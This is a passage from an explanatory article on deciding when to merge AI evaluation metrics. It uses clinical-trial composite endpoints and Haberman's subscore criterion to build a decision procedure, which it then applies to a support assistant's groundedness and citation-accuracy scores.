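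The DREAM trial shows how a merged metric can mislead. It tested whether the drug rosiglitazone prevented diabetes in people at high risk, and counted new diabetes and death as a single outcome. That outcome occurred in 11.6 percent of people on the drug and 26.0 percent on placebo. Diabetes was far more common than death, so it determined the combined result. The drug reduced only diabetes, but a reader could infer from the combined figures that it also saved lives.

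In the LIFE trial, the outcomes were closer in importance, but the treatment affected them differently. Patients on losartan had fewer cardiovascular deaths, strokes and heart attacks combined than patients on an older blood-pressure drug. Only the reduction in strokes was clear, and heart attacks were slightly, though not significantly, more common on losartan. In the HOPE trial, ramipril reduced the same three outcomes by similar proportions, about 20 to 30 percent each, so the combined result of 14.0 percent against 17.8 percent on placebo was a fair summary.

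Effects can also cancel out when outcomes are combined. A trial of two blood thinners found fewer heart attacks with heparin and fewer major bleeds with bivalirudin, but no significant difference in the combined outcome. A doctor treating someone with a high risk of bleeding would want to know about the difference in bleeds. *A comparison of methods for analysing multiple outcome measures* adds that combining outcomes with opposite effects can greatly reduce a trial's chance of detecting any effect.

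In one of the review's successful examples, researchers compared replacing intravenous catheters on a schedule with replacing them only when necessary. They combined inflammation of the vein and leakage of fluid into the surrounding tissue into one outcome. Leakage was more common, but it can itself be a sign of inflammation, and in both cases the catheter has failed and a nurse has to replace it. Knowing which problem occurred would rarely change what the nurse does next, and that consideration matters for software too.

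### Where the rules disagree

The OTBench rule is about what the metrics mean, Haberman's criterion is about noise, and the clinical conditions are about consequences. The same pair can pass one and fail another:

| Situation | OTBench rule | Haberman's criterion | Clinical conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different properties that are closely related and noisily measured | Keep both | Report the total | Depends on importance and effects |
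| A rare, severe failure and a common, mild one | Keep both | Report the total if the rare failure's score is too noisy | Keep both |
| Different failures that are equally serious and respond alike | Keep both | Depends on noise | Combine |

*Polish translation and validation of the student satisfaction and self-confidence in learning* gives a real example of the first situation, using a questionnaire answered by 827 healthcare students. The answers fitted a model in which satisfaction and self-confidence were separate but closely related constructs. Yet the total score predicted true satisfaction better than the satisfaction score did (0.80 against 0.71), and true self-confidence better than the self-confidence score did (0.90 against 0.71). The constructs are distinguishable, but the questionnaire is too imprecise to give useful separate scores.

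An AI team can often solve this problem by running more cases, whereas a testing company can't easily make students sit a test three times as long. The earlier sub-score, with a reliability of 0.70, failed because the total predicted 0.81. With three times as many questions throughout the test, its reliability would rise to 0.875 and the total's prediction only to 0.870, so the sub-score would just pass. With unlimited questions, the sub-score's reliability would approach 1, while the total could never predict more than 0.95² = 0.90. Failing Haberman's criterion therefore means that the current data can't support a separate score, not that the two properties are the same.

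For a rare, severe failure, such as revealing a customer's address, the clinical conditions should take priority. The leak rate may be too noisy to rank versions, but the team has to act on even a single leak. Counting leaks together with misplaced links would repeat the DREAM trial's mistake, because misplaced links are more common and would determine the total.

The disagreement in the last row comes from different purposes. A heart attack and a stroke are different constructs, but a patient deciding whether to take a drug may reasonably want to know the chance of either. Similarly, a team that cares equally about different failures can combine them into one number for a release decision, but not for deciding what to repair.

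### A decision procedure

The following procedure is for replacing two metrics with one. A team that only wants to combine them into a headline score can be less strict, because it keeps both metrics. A team should choose its thresholds before it calculates the correlation, as the FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) advises drug companies to specify their outcomes and analyses in advance.

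1. Do the metrics rank versions alike, and is the result stable? A reasonable starting point is OTBench's rule of at least 0.85, with a lower end of at least 0.70. The team should resample whole versions if it wants the answer to apply to future ones. It should also check the correlation among versions as similar as those it will be choosing between. A strongly negative correlation is a trade-off, so the team should keep both metrics.
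2. Do they measure the same construct? The team should write down what each metric estimates, then test this with edits that change only one property.
3. Would the same remedy fix both kinds of failure? To find out, the team has to read cases that fail only one metric. If an engineer would need to know which metric failed before starting work, the team should keep both.
4. Are the failures similarly severe, and do changes to the system affect them alike? The team should compare how much harm each failure does, how often it occurs, and whether recent changes moved the two metrics in the same direction.
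5. When will the team check again? It should set a date, for example three months ahead, and check sooner if it changes the underlying model, the scoring rules or the mix of questions, or starts training on the remaining metric.

If the answer to any of the first four questions is no, the team should keep both metrics. It can then use Haberman's criterion to check whether each has enough cases to report separately. If a metric doesn't, the team can run more cases or combine its score with the total, as in the mathematics example.

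The second question is the hardest to answer from existing scores. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) offers another source of evidence. It records which of a language model's internal features are active when the model reads each benchmark's questions, and treats two benchmarks as similar if they activate many of the same features. This could help a team compare two benchmarks without scoring many models on both. But it couldn't distinguish groundedness from citation accuracy, because the support team calculates both from answers to the same questions, which would activate the same features regardless of how each metric is scored.

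### Applying the procedure to the support assistant

The table shows the procedure applied to two pairs of metrics. The first pair is groundedness and citation accuracy. The second is two ways of calculating citation accuracy: pooling all citations, or calculating a percentage for each answer and averaging the percentages. Suppose these two calculations rank versions A to H identically, except that two neighbouring versions are swapped.

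| Question | Groundedness and citation accuracy | Pooled and per-answer citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stable correlation? | No: 0.93, but the interval starts at 0.63 | Yes: 0.98, and the interval starts at 0.86 |
| Same construct? | No: one concerns unsupported claims, the other misplaced links | Yes: both measure how often a link supports its sentence |
| Same remedy? | No: 115 of the 155 failing answers fail only one metric | Yes: both count the same wrong links |
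| Similar severity and effects? | No: an invented refund rule does more harm, and a recent change moved the metrics in opposite directions | Yes, unless the number of citations per answer changes |
| Decision | Keep both | Keep one and set a date to check again |

The first pair fails at the first question because eight versions are too few. If rho stayed at 0.93, the lower end of the interval would reach 0.70 with about 10 to 13 versions, depending on the approximation. If rho were only 0.85, the team would need 30 to 38 versions. Including the ninth version lowers rho to 0.85 and widens the interval to 0.41–0.97, so one unusual version can undo the progress from having more data.

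More versions wouldn't change the answers to the other questions. Even with a correlation of 0.95 across 100 versions, invented rules and misplaced links would still need different repairs. The pair meets only one of the clinical conditions, which is that the two failures are about equally common. In the next version, one increased and the other decreased, much as heart attacks and bleeding moved in opposite directions in the blood thinner trial.

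Haberman's criterion would instead have favored merging the two metrics. If both vary by 2 points between repeats, their reliabilities across A to H are 0.93 and 0.96. The Pearson correlation between their scores is 0.97, which rises to about 1.03 after correcting for noise. Sinharay and colleagues take such impossible values to mean that the sub-scores add nothing to the total. That is a fair description of A to H, because those versions mostly improved on both metrics together. But it would have been bad advice for judging the ninth version, whose groundedness was 9 points lower than predicted from its citation accuracy.

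The team should keep whichever of the two ways of calculating citation accuracy better matches what customers experience. It should also save the individual citation results so it can recalculate the dropped metric later without running the assistant again. If a version of the assistant cites far fewer passages, or many more in long answers, the team would have reason to recalculate the dropped metric before the planned date.

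The decision to keep both groundedness and citation accuracy also deserves an occasional review. If the team rebuilt the assistant to quote only passages from the help documents, and the software added each link automatically, invented claims and misplaced links might almost disappear. Most of the remaining failures might then come from the search step. The same fix could then improve both metrics, which would give the team a reason to go through the questions again.
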